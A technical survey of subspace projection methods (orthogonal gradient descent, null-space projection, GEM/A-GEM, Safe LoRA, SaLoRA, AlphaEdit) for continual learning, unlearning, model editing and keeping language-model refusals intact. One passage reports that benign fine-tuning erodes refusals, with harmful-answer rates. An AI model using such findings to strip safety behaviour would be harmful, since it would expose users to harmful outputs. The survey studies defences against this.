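# Subspace projection methods in continual learning, unlearning and safety preservation

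## Background: how training objectives interfere and what a projection does

Training a neural network on one thing often damages something else it could do. Subspace projection methods aim to reduce this damage by limiting the directions in which the network's weights may move during training. The idea comes from continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers later applied it to machine unlearning, which removes something from a trained model, and to preserving a language model's safety behaviour through later training.

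Four groups of methods make up most of the field. Orthogonal gradient descent removes the part of each update that would change the network's outputs on old tasks. Null-space projection allows only weight changes that do not change how the network processes a recorded set of inputs. Gradient surgery alters an update only when two training objectives conflict. Direction-constrained fine-tuning blocks or penalises movement along one or a few specified directions.

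### Weights, loss and the first-order estimate

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a long list of numbers, its weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on some set of examples. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight: the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. One update step moves all the weights a little way downhill:

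w ← w − ηg

Here w is the weights, g is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number. Training repeats the step many times, each time on a new batch of examples. Each step depends only on the current batch, which *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) gives as a probable reason why networks forget.

Now suppose that a second loss, Lₚ, measures some protected behaviour, meaning whatever the update must leave unchanged. For a small change Δw in the weights,

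Lₚ(w + Δw) ≈ Lₚ(w) + ⟨gₚ, Δw⟩

where gₚ is the gradient of the protected loss. The angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The change in the protected loss is therefore roughly the inner product of its gradient with the update. If the update is −ηg, that comes to −η⟨gₚ, g⟩. When the two gradients have a negative inner product they conflict, and the new training makes the protected loss rise. When the inner product is zero the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles), and the protected loss stays where it was.

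In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build their method on this estimate. They make the update orthogonal to the gradient of every protected loss, so that, to first order, none of those losses changes. The estimate uses only the slope at the current weights and ignores how the slope changes as the weights move. The resulting error is tiny for one short step but may not be over thousands of steps.

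To determine which directions later updates should avoid, Farajtabar and colleagues use the gradient of the network's outputs rather than the gradient of its loss. Once the network has learned an example well, the loss on that example is near its minimum of zero. The loss gradient is then also close to zero and barely indicates which direction to avoid, even though a later update could still change the output.

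The more familiar remedies for forgetting, replay and regularisation, both alter the loss. Replay mixes stored old examples into the new training data, and regularisation adds a penalty for changing the weights or the outputs. Gradient projection changes only the route that training takes, leaving the loss and its minima the same. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) describes this as the distinction between *what* to optimise and *how* to optimise.

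### Forgetting, unlearning and lost refusals

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on old tasks when a network trains on new ones without access to the old data. Training should change the network's output on the new task without changing its output on the old tasks' inputs. Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network on five versions of a handwritten-digit problem in turn, each with the pixels shuffled in a different order. After the fifth, ordinary training left it with 60.6% accuracy on the first version, compared with 93.2% for a network that could keep revisiting all the data. Language models in common use seem to forget less. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models before and after further training and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. They counted individual questions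 that a model had answered correctly before and got wrong afterwards, because an average can hide such losses behind gains elsewhere. They also corrected for chance, since two models guessing at random on two-option questions would appear to show 25% forgetting. Even the corrected count may include knowledge that the model still has but that is harder to elicit.

Unlearning divides the data into two parts that do not overlap. The forget set holds the examples whose influence must be removed, for instance because someone has asked for their data to be deleted, and the retain set represents everything on which the model should behave as before. Ideally, the resulting model looks as if it had never seen the forget set, though it may still perform well on it. In *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (Hoang, Rana and colleagues, 2023), an image classifier retrained from scratch without 500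 of its training pictures misclassified 9.3% of them, about the same as its 9.8% error on new pictures. Retraining is too slow for routine use, and the retain set is often incomplete. *Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Whisper large-V3, a speech recogniser trained on more than five million hours of unpublished recordings. Anyone without those recordings who wants it to forget something must use a small public substitute. When deletion requests are repeated, earlier deletions also need protection because a later update can undo them, as *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) points out.

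The third problem concerns refusals. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and customers then fine-tune those models on smaller datasets of their own. Fine-tuning should add the new skill without changing how the model responds to harmful prompts. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that even benign fine-tuning, on data with no harmful content, can weaken refusals. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and measured the share graded 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a standard set of everyday instructions, that share rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect, with models going from almost no unsafe answers to as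 many as 85.7% after training on 100 benign examples, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10% under comparable training.

In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) formulate the refusal problem as minimising the loss on the new task while changing the model's output on any harmful prompt by at most a small amount ε. Replacing the harmful prompts with old tasks gives the continual learning problem, and replacing them with a retain set gives the unlearning problem. The formulation also covers the reverse case that Sun and colleagues study, where safety training is the new task and general ability suffers.

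Guo and colleagues found that benign examples with little gradient conflict damaged refusals about as much as examples picked at random. If gradient conflict were the main cause of lost refusals, the low-conflict examples should have done little harm. A method that removes only the conflict visible at the start may therefore address only part of the problem.

### Subspaces and projectors

A subspace consists of all linear combinations of a chosen set of directions. Its orthogonal complement contains every direction at right angles to all of them. Any update splits in exactly one way into a part inside the subspace and a part in the complement. If the chosen directions have length one and are orthogonal to each other, the split can be computed with a matrix U whose columns are those directions. Multiplying an update by Uᵀ (U with rows and columns exchanged) gives the distance it moves along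 each chosen direction, and multiplying the result by U turns those distances back into an update. The matrix UUᵀ therefore keeps only the part inside the subspace, which is called projecting onto the subspace. The matrix I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, keeps only the part in the complement, which is called projecting out the subspace.

In a network with two weights, an update of (3, 4) has an inner product of 3 with the chosen direction (1, 0). Projecting the update onto that direction gives (3, 0), and projecting the direction out of the update gives (0, 4).

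Whether to keep the part of an update that lies along a direction or the part orthogonal to it depends on what the direction represents. If (1, 0) is the gradient of a protected loss, the full update (3, 4) raises that loss by about 3, while the projected-out update (0, 4) leaves it roughly unchanged. But if (1, 0) is a direction in which the weights can move safely, and changing the second weight does harm, the update to keep is (3, 0). The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so deciding which one applies takes evidence about the model.

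The two operations also remove very different amounts of the update when there are many weights. In this example, the original update has length 5, projecting out leaves 4 and projecting onto leaves 3. With 200 chosen directions among a million weights, an update in a random direction would have on average 0.02% of its squared length inside the subspace, so projecting out would remove almost none of it and projecting onto would remove nearly all of it. The gap is usually narrower in practice, because real updates are not random and subspaces built layer by layer can be much larger relative to the space they sit in.

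### Null space, singular value decomposition and LoRA

Many methods work on one layer of the network at a time. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, so changing the weights by ΔW shifts the output by ΔWx. If ΔWx is zero for every recorded input, the layer's outputs on those inputs do not change, however large ΔW is. A weight change meets this condition if it acts only on the null space of the recorded inputs, which is the set of directions orthogonal to all of them. For example, if the only recorded input is (1, 0) and one row of ΔW is (3, 4), that row shifts the output by 3. Projecting out the recorded input's direction turns the row into (0, 4), which reduces the shift to 0. An unrecorded input such as (1, 1) still produces a shift of 4, so the projection protects only the recorded inputs and similar ones.

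Staying inside the null space of some inputs means avoiding the directions those inputs span, so null-space methods work by projecting out those directions. They fit easily into ordinary training because a layer's gradient is a combination of the layer's inputs, as Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) explain in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*.

Singular value decomposition is the usual tool for finding the directions. It writes any matrix R as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are orthogonal directions of length one, as are those of V, and Σ contains non-negative numbers, the singular values, in descending order. If the columns of R are recorded inputs, the first column of U is the direction in which the inputs are strongest overall, the second is the strongest direction orthogonal to the first, and so on. Saha and colleagues keep the smallest number of leading directions that accounts for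 a set share of the sum of R's squared entries.

A cut-off like this is nearly always needed because few singular values from real data are exactly zero. Adam-NSCL, which *LibContinual* (2025) reviews, instead starts from the smallest singular value and treats directions whose singular values lie within a set multiple of it as null space. A strict cut-off protects more but leaves less room for learning, a drawback *LibContinual* notes for both methods. Room is scarcest when the two sets of data are alike. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* treats it as an open question whether enough null space remains to unlearn dangerous knowledge that is close to harmless knowledge in the same field.

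Most of the experiments on language models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead of full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes W and learns an added matrix BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension r is the rank. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full update has about 16.8 million trainable parameters, and a LoRA update of rank 8 has 65,536. B normally starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The rank limits how many directions an update can use, but not which ones, and LoRA alone does not keep a model safe. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to distinguish harmful from harmless exchanges using a chat model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. After the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, the same classifiers lost more than 10% of their accuracy at every layer.

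### The choices that separate the methods

Methods that use the same projector formula can still behave very differently, because they can build U from different material. Some use gradients, layer inputs or other activations, all of which require data that shows the protected behaviour. Others use the difference between two sets of weights. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and treats the result, the alignment displacement, as a direction to trust. This needs no examples, but it does need the base model, and Li and colleagues object that a user may not have it. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same displacement during training but penalises departures from it without forbidding them, so strictly speaking it changes the loss.

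Directions computed only once become outdated as the weights change, and in continual learning it may be impossible to recompute them because the old data is gone. Recomputing them at every step keeps them current but requires extra computation and constant access to the protected data. The table includes one example of gradient surgery, Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory, which Hess and colleagues describe.

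| Method | What it protects | Source of the subspace | Where the subspace lives | Avoid or stay inside | Refresh during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal gradient descent, Farajtabar and colleagues | Old tasks | Samples from each finished task | Output gradients | Avoid | None; new directions join after each task |
| Gradient Projection Memory, Saha and colleagues | Old tasks | Samples from each finished task | Layer inputs | Avoid | None; new directions join after each task |
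| Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory, as in Hess and colleagues | Old tasks | Stored old examples | Loss gradients | Avoid, only in case of conflict | Every step |
| Projected-Gradient Unlearning, Hoang and colleagues | Retained knowledge | Full training set minus the forget set | Layer inputs | Avoid | None; one computation per deletion request |
| OrthoGrad, Shamsian and colleagues | Retained knowledge | A batch from the retain set | Loss gradients, one per example | Avoid | Every step |
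| OGPSA, Sun and colleagues | General ability | Small reference sets | Loss gradients | Avoid | At a fixed interval of steps |
| SaLoRA, Li and colleagues | Refusals | About 300 harmful prompts with safe answers | Activations (layer outputs) | Avoid | None |
| GuardSpace, Zhang and colleagues | Refusals | Harmful prompts | Layer inputs | Avoid, by staying in their null space | None |
| Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues | Refusals | Base and safety-trained weights; no examples | Weight differences | Stay inside | None; one projection after training, on selected layers |
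| AsFT, Yang and colleagues | Refusals | Base and safety-trained weights; no examples | Weight differences | Stay inside, through a penalty | None |

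## Theory of projecting out: orthogonal gradient descent and null-space updates

Orthogonal gradient descent works with gradients over all the network's weights at once, while null-space projection works with the inputs to one layer at a time. This difference determines how far the weights can move before the protection fails, how much memory each method needs and how many tasks fit into one network.

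### Orthogonal gradient descent, step by step

Suppose a network trained on task A has weights w_A and must now learn task B without A's data. Let fⱼ(x; w) be the network's j-th output on input x. In a classifier, this is the score for class j before conversion to a probability. The gradient ∇fⱼ(x; w_A) is the direction in weight space that changes this output fastest, and a small step at right angles to it leaves the output unchanged to first order. Farajtabar and colleagues therefore require every update for task B to be orthogonal to such gradients from task A.

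With n old examples and c classes, there are n × c of these gradients. For each example, Farajtabar and colleagues keep only the gradient of the correct class's output, which cuts storage by a factor of c and worked slightly better in their tests than keeping them all. They also keep only a sample of the examples, 200 in their digit experiments.

The stored gradients usually overlap, so subtracting the new gradient's component along each of them in turn would remove some parts more than once. The Gram–Schmidt procedure prevents this. The first stored gradient becomes v₁. Each later one loses its components along all the earlier v's, and the remainder becomes the next v:

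vᵢ = ∇f(xᵢ; w_A) − Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (⟨∇f(xᵢ; w_A), vⱼ⟩ / ⟨vⱼ, vⱼ⟩) vⱼ

During training on task B, the method computes the ordinary loss gradient g and subtracts its components along every v:

g⊥ = g − Σᵢ (⟨g, vᵢ⟩ / ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩) vᵢ

The weights then move by −ηg⊥ instead of −ηg. For example, stored gradients of (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) give v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1, 0), so a new gradient of (2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 0, 4). Subtracting its components along the two stored gradients would have given (−2.5, 0.5, 4), which isn't orthogonal to either of them. When task B ends, its output gradients go through the same procedure and join the set.

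The projected step still reduces the loss on task B, or at worst leaves it unchanged to first order. To see this, write g = g⊥ + s, where s is the part that the method removed. Since s is a combination of the v's and g⊥ is orthogonal to all of them, ⟨g⊥, s⟩ = 0. Hence

⟨−g⊥, g⟩ = −⟨g⊥, g⊥⟩ − ⟨g⊥, s⟩ = −‖g⊥‖²

where ‖g⊥‖ is the length of g⊥. A small step changes the new loss by about −η‖g⊥‖², which is never positive. In the example, the loss falls at a rate of 16 per unit of learning rate, compared with 29 for the full gradient. If g lies entirely within the stored directions, g⊥ is zero and the network learns nothing. The proof therefore rules out steps in the wrong direction but does not promise that the network will learn task B.

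The method is also approximate. The update should be orthogonal to the gradients of the old outputs at the current weights, but computing those gradients would require the old data, so Farajtabar and colleagues use the gradients at w_A instead. They argue that large networks have many good solutions, so one that suits both tasks should lie close to w_A, where the gradients have barely changed. Large learning rates undermine this assumption, and they found that the method performs worse with them.

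### Why the method stores output gradients

The loss gradient on an old example is a weighted sum of the output gradients. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss,

∇L = Σⱼ (aⱼ − yⱼ) ∇fⱼ

where aⱼ is the probability the network gives to class j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the weight on that class's output gradient is −0.01, and the weights on all the others add up to 0.01. At a perfect fit every weight is zero, so the loss gradient vanishes even if the output gradients are large.

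The loss gradient merges c output gradients into a single combination, with weights that depend on the small errors remaining at the end of training. A later update can be orthogonal to that combination and still change the network's answers. Averaging over a batch makes this worse, because the examples with the largest remaining errors dominate the average. A short gradient is not a problem in itself, because projection uses only its direction.

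However, storing output gradients takes a lot of memory. Each has as many entries as the network has weights, so keeping 200 of them for a model with 8 billion weights would mean storing 1.6 trillion numbers per task. Working layer by layer takes much less memory. In digit experiments, Saha and colleagues needed about 400 times less memory for Gradient Projection Memory than for orthogonal gradient descent.

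### The null-space rule, from one layer to the whole network

In a linear layer, every row of the gradient for a single input is a multiple of that input, so a method needs to record only inputs to control the directions of the rows. For a layer with weights W, input x, target y and squared-error loss ½‖Wx − y‖², the gradient with respect to W is (Wx − y)xᵀ. With other losses and further layers on top, it is still δxᵀ, where δ is an error signal from the later layers. The same approach works for convolutional layers, which image networks use, because a convolution amounts to multiplying small patches of the image by a weight matrix.

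Let the columns of X be a layer's recorded inputs on old data. Any weight change ΔW with ΔWX = 0, however large, leaves the layer's outputs on those inputs unchanged.

In a deep network, though, the inputs recorded at the fifth layer stay correct only if the first four layers keep producing them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, prove by induction that they do. The first layer's inputs are the old data, which no weight change can alter, and the condition ΔW₁X₁ = 0 keeps that layer's outputs the same. Those outputs pass through a fixed nonlinear function, so the second layer still receives the recorded inputs X₂. The condition ΔW₂X₂ = 0 then keeps the second layer's outputs the same, and so on up to the last layer. The update therefore leaves the network's output on the old data unchanged and the recorded inputs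 correct at every layer, so the same reasoning applies to every later update.

The proof assumes that the condition holds in every linear layer at every step and that everything else in the network stays fixed. Image networks often contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations and have trainable parameters. Saha and colleagues satisfy the second assumption by training these parameters on the first task only. Wang and colleagues instead penalise changes to them, which satisfies it only approximately.

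Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each entry of the gradient according to its recent history. Rescaling a projected gradient could push the update back into the forbidden directions, so Wang and colleagues' method, Adam-NSCL, projects Adam's update instead. This protects the old outputs but weakens the descent argument, because the projected update cannot point against Adam's update but could in principle point against the true gradient. In their experiments, the training loss on new tasks did fall. Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026), in *Learning in the Null Space*, build the restriction into the weights by writing ΔW as the product of a trainable matrix and a frozen one that contains only permitted directions, much as LoRA uses two thin matrices. No optimiser can then leave the permitted subspace.

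### XXᵀ and the missing null space

The matrix X gains a column with every recorded input, but XXᵀ stays the same size. For a layer with input dimension 4,096, XXᵀ has about 16.8 million entries. A method can build it up by adding xxᵀ for each input x and then discarding x.

X and XXᵀ impose the same condition on an update ΔW. If ΔWX = 0, then ΔWXXᵀ = 0. Conversely, if ΔWXXᵀ = 0, multiplying on the right by ΔWᵀ gives (ΔWX)(ΔWX)ᵀ = 0. The diagonal entries of this product are the squared lengths of the rows of ΔWX, so every row is zero.

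The eigenvectors of XXᵀ are orthogonal directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the sum of the recorded inputs' squared components along it. An eigenvalue of zero means that no recorded input has a component along that direction. The method collects the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero as the columns of a matrix N, forms the projector P = NNᵀ, and replaces ΔW with ΔWP.

If no eigenvalue is exactly zero, the rule forbids every update, so the methods treat eigenvalues below a cut-off as zero. Wang and colleagues measured how much their cut-off leaves out in ResNet-18, a standard image network. In every layer, the directions with eigenvalues up to 50 times the smallest accounted for less than 5% of the sum of all eigenvalues.

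With this approximation, the size of the update matters again. If one row of ΔW has length s and points along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the total squared shift in the recorded outputs is s²λ. For λ = 0.01, increasing the row's length from 1 to 100 raises the total squared shift from 0.01 to 100. Pham and colleagues derive a similar general bound, in which the shift on any recorded input is at most the cut-off for small singular values times the size of the trainable matrix. They keep that matrix small by penalising large weights.

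Errors also pass from layer to layer. Once the first layer's outputs shift slightly, the second layer no longer receives its recorded inputs, and part of the shift may lie in directions in which the second layer's projector allows updates.

A cut-off based on total energy, the sum of squared lengths, can also miss rare inputs. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) keeps 99% of the energy of earlier inputs and shows that, on average, little of an input lies outside the protected subspace. But suppose 5 out of 1,000 recorded inputs, all of equal length, point in a direction in which the others have no component. These five account for 0.5% of the energy, so a 99% rule can leave their direction entirely unprotected while the average portion outside the subspace stays small.

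Experiments confirm that the cut-off trades protection against room to learn. Saha and colleagues measured ΔWx, the shift in a layer's output on old inputs, and found that it shrank towards zero as they protected a larger share of the energy. Pham and colleagues found heavy forgetting and poor learning at extreme cut-offs, and left the choice of cut-off as an open problem.

### When orthogonality guarantees no forgetting

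The induction proof is about outputs. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning*, begin with the loss instead. They define forgetting as the rise in an old task's loss since the end of training on that task. After the weights have moved by Δ from the old solution,

forgetting ≈ ⟨∇L, Δ⟩ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Their theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that training on each task ends near a minimum, which makes the slope term vanish. The second is that the solutions to all the tasks lie close together, which makes the terms beyond H negligible. Under these assumptions, a sequence of tasks causes no forgetting if and only if every new task's total weight change satisfies

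Δᵀ(H₁ + H₂ + … )Δ = 0

with one Hessian for each earlier task. In other words, the weights may move only in directions where all the old losses are flat.

Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that orthogonal gradient descent meets this condition when the first assumption holds. For a well-fitted task, the Hessian consists almost entirely of products of output gradients, so an update orthogonal to those gradients removes both the first-order and second-order terms, at least at the old solution. Curvature may differ further away, which is one way an initially harmless update can later do damage.

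For Gradient Projection Memory, they prove a stronger result that needs neither assumption and holds anywhere in weight space. It requires that the network use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and that the Hessian have no interaction between weights in different layers. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by induction without either requirement, provided that the constraint holds exactly, because their proof never approximates the loss.

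Lanzillotta and colleagues tested the difference on five versions of a digit task, each with images rotated by a different angle. At a learning rate of 0.01, orthogonal gradient descent forgot about as much as plain gradient descent, while Gradient Projection Memory forgot little. At a rate of 0.00001, the two projection methods performed equally well. Under plain training, the average distance between the weights and an old task's solution was 8.19 at the high rate and 1.23 at the low one. This supports the explanation that orthogonal gradient descent fails when the weights move too far. Lowering the rate this much is hardly practical, because it also limits how much the network can learn.

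None of this helps if no single set of weights suits all the tasks. In *The Ideal Continual Learner*, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) assume that at least one set of weights minimises every task's loss. Under this assumption, they prove that orthogonal gradient descent for linear regression finds a solution that is optimal for the new task and all the old ones. Gradient Projection Memory and Adam-NSCL approximate the same procedure, because the output gradient of a linear model with one output is its input.

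Two small examples show why the assumption matters. Let the model's output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the first task require an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), so that w₁ = 1. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves only w₂ free. If the second task requires an output of 3 for the input (1, 1), training can set w₂ = 2 and satisfy both tasks. If the second task instead requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 0), its whole gradient lies along the direction that was projected out, so the model stays at w₁ = 1 however long training continues. Peng and colleagues describe this failure as being obsessed with the past. Plain gradient descent would have learned the second task and forgotten the first.

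The guarantee for orthogonal gradient descent therefore covers only the stored examples, and only while the weights remain near the old solution. The guarantee for exact null-space projection holds however far the weights move, but it covers only the recorded inputs. Even a new input that is a linear combination of recorded ones is not fully protected. Its output from the first layer stays the same, but after the nonlinear function it may fall outside the span of the inputs recorded at the second layer. In a language model, each word the model writes also becomes part of its next input. Recording only the prompts therefore protects the probabilities for the first word of the answer, but the rest of the answer has no such guarantee unless the method also records typical answers.

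### How quickly the room runs out

If a layer has 4,096 inputs and each task occupies 500 input directions that no earlier task used, the first task trains without restriction. The second has 3,596 free directions, and the ninth has only 96, because the first eight occupy 4,000. Recording the ninth task's inputs fills the remaining space, so a tenth task cannot change the layer.

The free space fills more slowly when tasks share directions. If each task after the first adds only 200 new directions, some room remains for the nineteenth task but none for the twentieth. Saha and colleagues saw the space fill quickly when tasks had little in common. After training on five different image datasets one after another, their method had blocked 78% of the gradient space, and they note that no new learning is possible once the space is full.

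Orthogonal gradient descent is hardly affected by this limit. If the layer also has 4,096 outputs, its weight space has about 16.8 million dimensions, and storing 200 gradients per task would fill it only after more than 80,000 tasks. In the null-space method, each recorded input direction blocks 4,096 dimensions of weight space, one for each output, so 500 directions block about 2 million dimensions, or 12% of the layer. To preserve the layer's response to old inputs however far the weights move, the null-space rule forbids every weight change that would alter that response, including changes that later layers would have cancelled out.

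How much a layer can learn from a new task also depends on where the task's inputs lie, not just on the number of free directions. Projection turns an example's gradient δxᵀ into δ(Px)ᵀ, which keeps a fraction ‖Px‖²/‖x‖² of its squared norm. If the new task's inputs lie mostly in occupied directions, little of the gradient remains, even when most of the layer's directions are free.

### From continual learning to model editing

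The idea of restricting a layer's updates based on its inputs from earlier tasks predates both Gradient Projection Memory and Adam-NSCL. Saha and colleagues credit it to Orthogonal Weight Modulation, a 2018 method that recalculates its projector at every training step, whereas the two 2021 methods compute theirs once per task. Gradient Projection Memory stores the directions those inputs occupy, and before adding directions from a new task, it removes the part of the new inputs that the stored directions already cover. Adam-NSCL stores XXᵀ and extracts the free directions from it. If both methods classified the same directions as occupied, they would have the same projector.

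Researchers then applied the idea to model editing, which changes individual facts in a language model by calculating a weight change directly, without a long training run. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) takes its null-space procedure from Adam-NSCL. (GuardSpace applies similar algebra to harmful prompts to preserve refusals.) *AlphaEdit* treats one weight matrix in each edited layer as a memory that maps keys to values. A key is the layer's input for a subject and a relation, such as "the latest Olympic Game was held in", and the value is the output that encodes the answer. An edit should map new keys K₁ to new values V₁ while preserving the current values of existing keys K₀.

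MEMIT, an earlier editing method, balances these two aims in a single least-squares problem. With D = V₁ − WK₁ for the required change in the outputs and Kₚ for the keys of earlier edits, its solution is

ΔW = DK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

AlphaEdit drops the term for K₀ and restricts the update to the null space of K₀ instead:

ΔW = DK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

The identity matrix comes from a penalty on the size of the update, and the Kₚ term comes from a penalty on disturbing earlier edits, which the projector does not protect. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, treat eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero and compute P only once.

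After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, a standard editing benchmark, AlphaEdit had a success rate of 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. It also scored higher on facts that should have stayed the same, at 67.9% against 51.6%. But the unedited model scored 89.5% on those facts, so AlphaEdit still caused considerable damage despite a proof that preserved knowledge does not change.

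*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) traces part of the damage to the missing null space. K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no zero eigenvalues, so every edit slightly changes the outputs for existing keys. On the keys that the projector was supposed to protect, this leakage kept growing over 2,000 edits and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which uses no projector. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) identifies a second source of error, since any finite sample of keys gives only an estimate of the null space. AlphaEdit also penalises large updates, so its results alone cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the projection, a question that *FisherEdit* (2026) raises.

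To reduce the leakage, Liu and colleagues restore the penalty on changing K₀ while keeping the projector. They also add earlier edits to the protected set, recomputing P only occasionally, for example every 1,000 edits. They report that the method still works after 10,000 edits. Protecting earlier edits also helped preserve the model's general ability. They argue that this protection stops successive edits from adding up in the same directions and so keeps the total weight change smaller, and they prove this for edits whose weight changes do not conflict with each other. The explanation also fits the s²λ estimate, by which larger updates leak more.

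*EvoEdit* (2025) likewise protects earlier edits with the projector instead of a penalty, because AlphaEdit's penalty for disturbing them grows with their number and increasingly restricts new edits. Using the projector avoids this growing penalty but leaves less space for new edits.

Projection can also weaken the edit itself when much of the new fact's key lies in occupied directions, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out. If only a tenth of the key's squared length lies in the permitted subspace, the smallest update that produces the desired output is about 3.2 times as long as for a key of the same length wholly inside that subspace. If both updates were spread the same way over nearly empty directions, the longer one would cause ten times as much squared leakage.

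## Theory of gradient surgery and of projecting onto a trusted subspace

Orthogonal gradient descent and null-space projection remove the blocked component from every update, even when it would help the old tasks. Gradient surgery checks the component's sign and removes it only if it would harm those tasks. This check requires an up-to-date gradient for the protected behaviour, so gradient surgery methods keep some of the old data and use it throughout training.

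### GEM and A-GEM: old losses as constraints

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, which stores a small set of examples from each finished task. While the network learns a new task, the loss on each earlier task's stored examples must not rise above its value when the new task began.

Comparing against that value directly would mean keeping a copy of the old network. GEM instead requires that no single step raise an old loss, which the first-order estimate turns into a condition on angles:

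⟨g, gₖ⟩ ≥ 0 for every old task k

Here g is the gradient of the new loss and gₖ is the gradient of the loss on task k's memory. If g meets every condition, GEM uses it unchanged. If not, GEM replaces it with the nearest vector that does:

minimise ½‖g̃ − g‖² subject to ⟨g̃, gₖ⟩ ≥ 0 for every old task k

The solution always has the form g̃ = g + Σₖ vₖgₖ, where every vₖ ≥ 0, so there is one unknown to solve for per old task rather than one per weight. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's image experiments, this meant about 20 unknowns instead of 1.1 million. The slow part is computing a gradient for every old task at every step.

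Averaged GEM, or A-GEM, avoids most of that expense. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the separate conditions with a single one on the average loss over all old tasks. They estimate its gradient, g_ref, from a random batch of stored examples. When ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is negative, the update uses

g̃ = g − (⟨g, g_ref⟩ / ⟨g_ref, g_ref⟩) g_ref

and otherwise it uses g.

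In the earlier two-weight example, (3, 4) was the weight change. Here it is the gradient of the new loss, so the weights move in the opposite direction, by −η(3, 4). If the protected gradient is (−1, 0), the inner product is −3 and the step would raise the protected loss at a rate of 3 per unit of learning rate, so A-GEM changes the gradient to (0, 4). If the protected gradient is (1, 0), the inner product is 3 and the step lowers both losses, so A-GEM leaves the gradient unchanged. Full projection would produce (0, 4) in both cases and give up the reduction in protected loss in the second.

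Hess and colleagues list as a drawback of orthogonal projection that it gives up the chance to improve on old tasks. GEM can improve on them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained it on a sequence of 20 rotated-digit tasks and found that, with one pass over each task, accuracy on earlier tasks rose by an average of 5 percentage points after later training. With five passes over each task, it fell by 2 points.

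Averaging gradients can hide harm to one task when another benefits. Suppose two old tasks have gradients (−1, 0) and (3, 0), with an average of (1, 0). If the new task's gradient is (3, 4), A-GEM leaves it unchanged, although the first task's loss rises at a rate of 3. GEM uses (0, 4) instead, which protects the first task but gives up the reduction in average loss. Chaudhry and colleagues accept this tradeoff, in which A-GEM protects the average loss better than GEM does but gives weaker protection against the worst loss on any one task.

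### Harm that the sampled gradient does not show

GEM's angle test assumes that the loss is close to linear over one step and that the memory represents the old tasks well. A-GEM's test is weaker because it checks only one direction per step. If the memory batch contains no example of some protected behaviour, an update can damage that behaviour without the test detecting a conflict.

Both methods also use loss gradients, which are close to zero while the protected behaviour is intact. For example, if the protected loss is ½w₁² and w₁ starts at 0, the protected gradient is zero, so A-GEM leaves the first step of −η(3, 4) unchanged and w₁ moves to −3η. The protected gradient is then (−3η, 0), which conflicts with (3, 4), so A-GEM holds w₁ fixed from the second step on. The damage stays at 4.5η², which is tiny for a small learning rate, but A-GEM does not repair it. Recomputing the protected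 gradient frequently therefore makes up for much of the weakness of loss gradients, provided that the same damage remains detectable in each batch.

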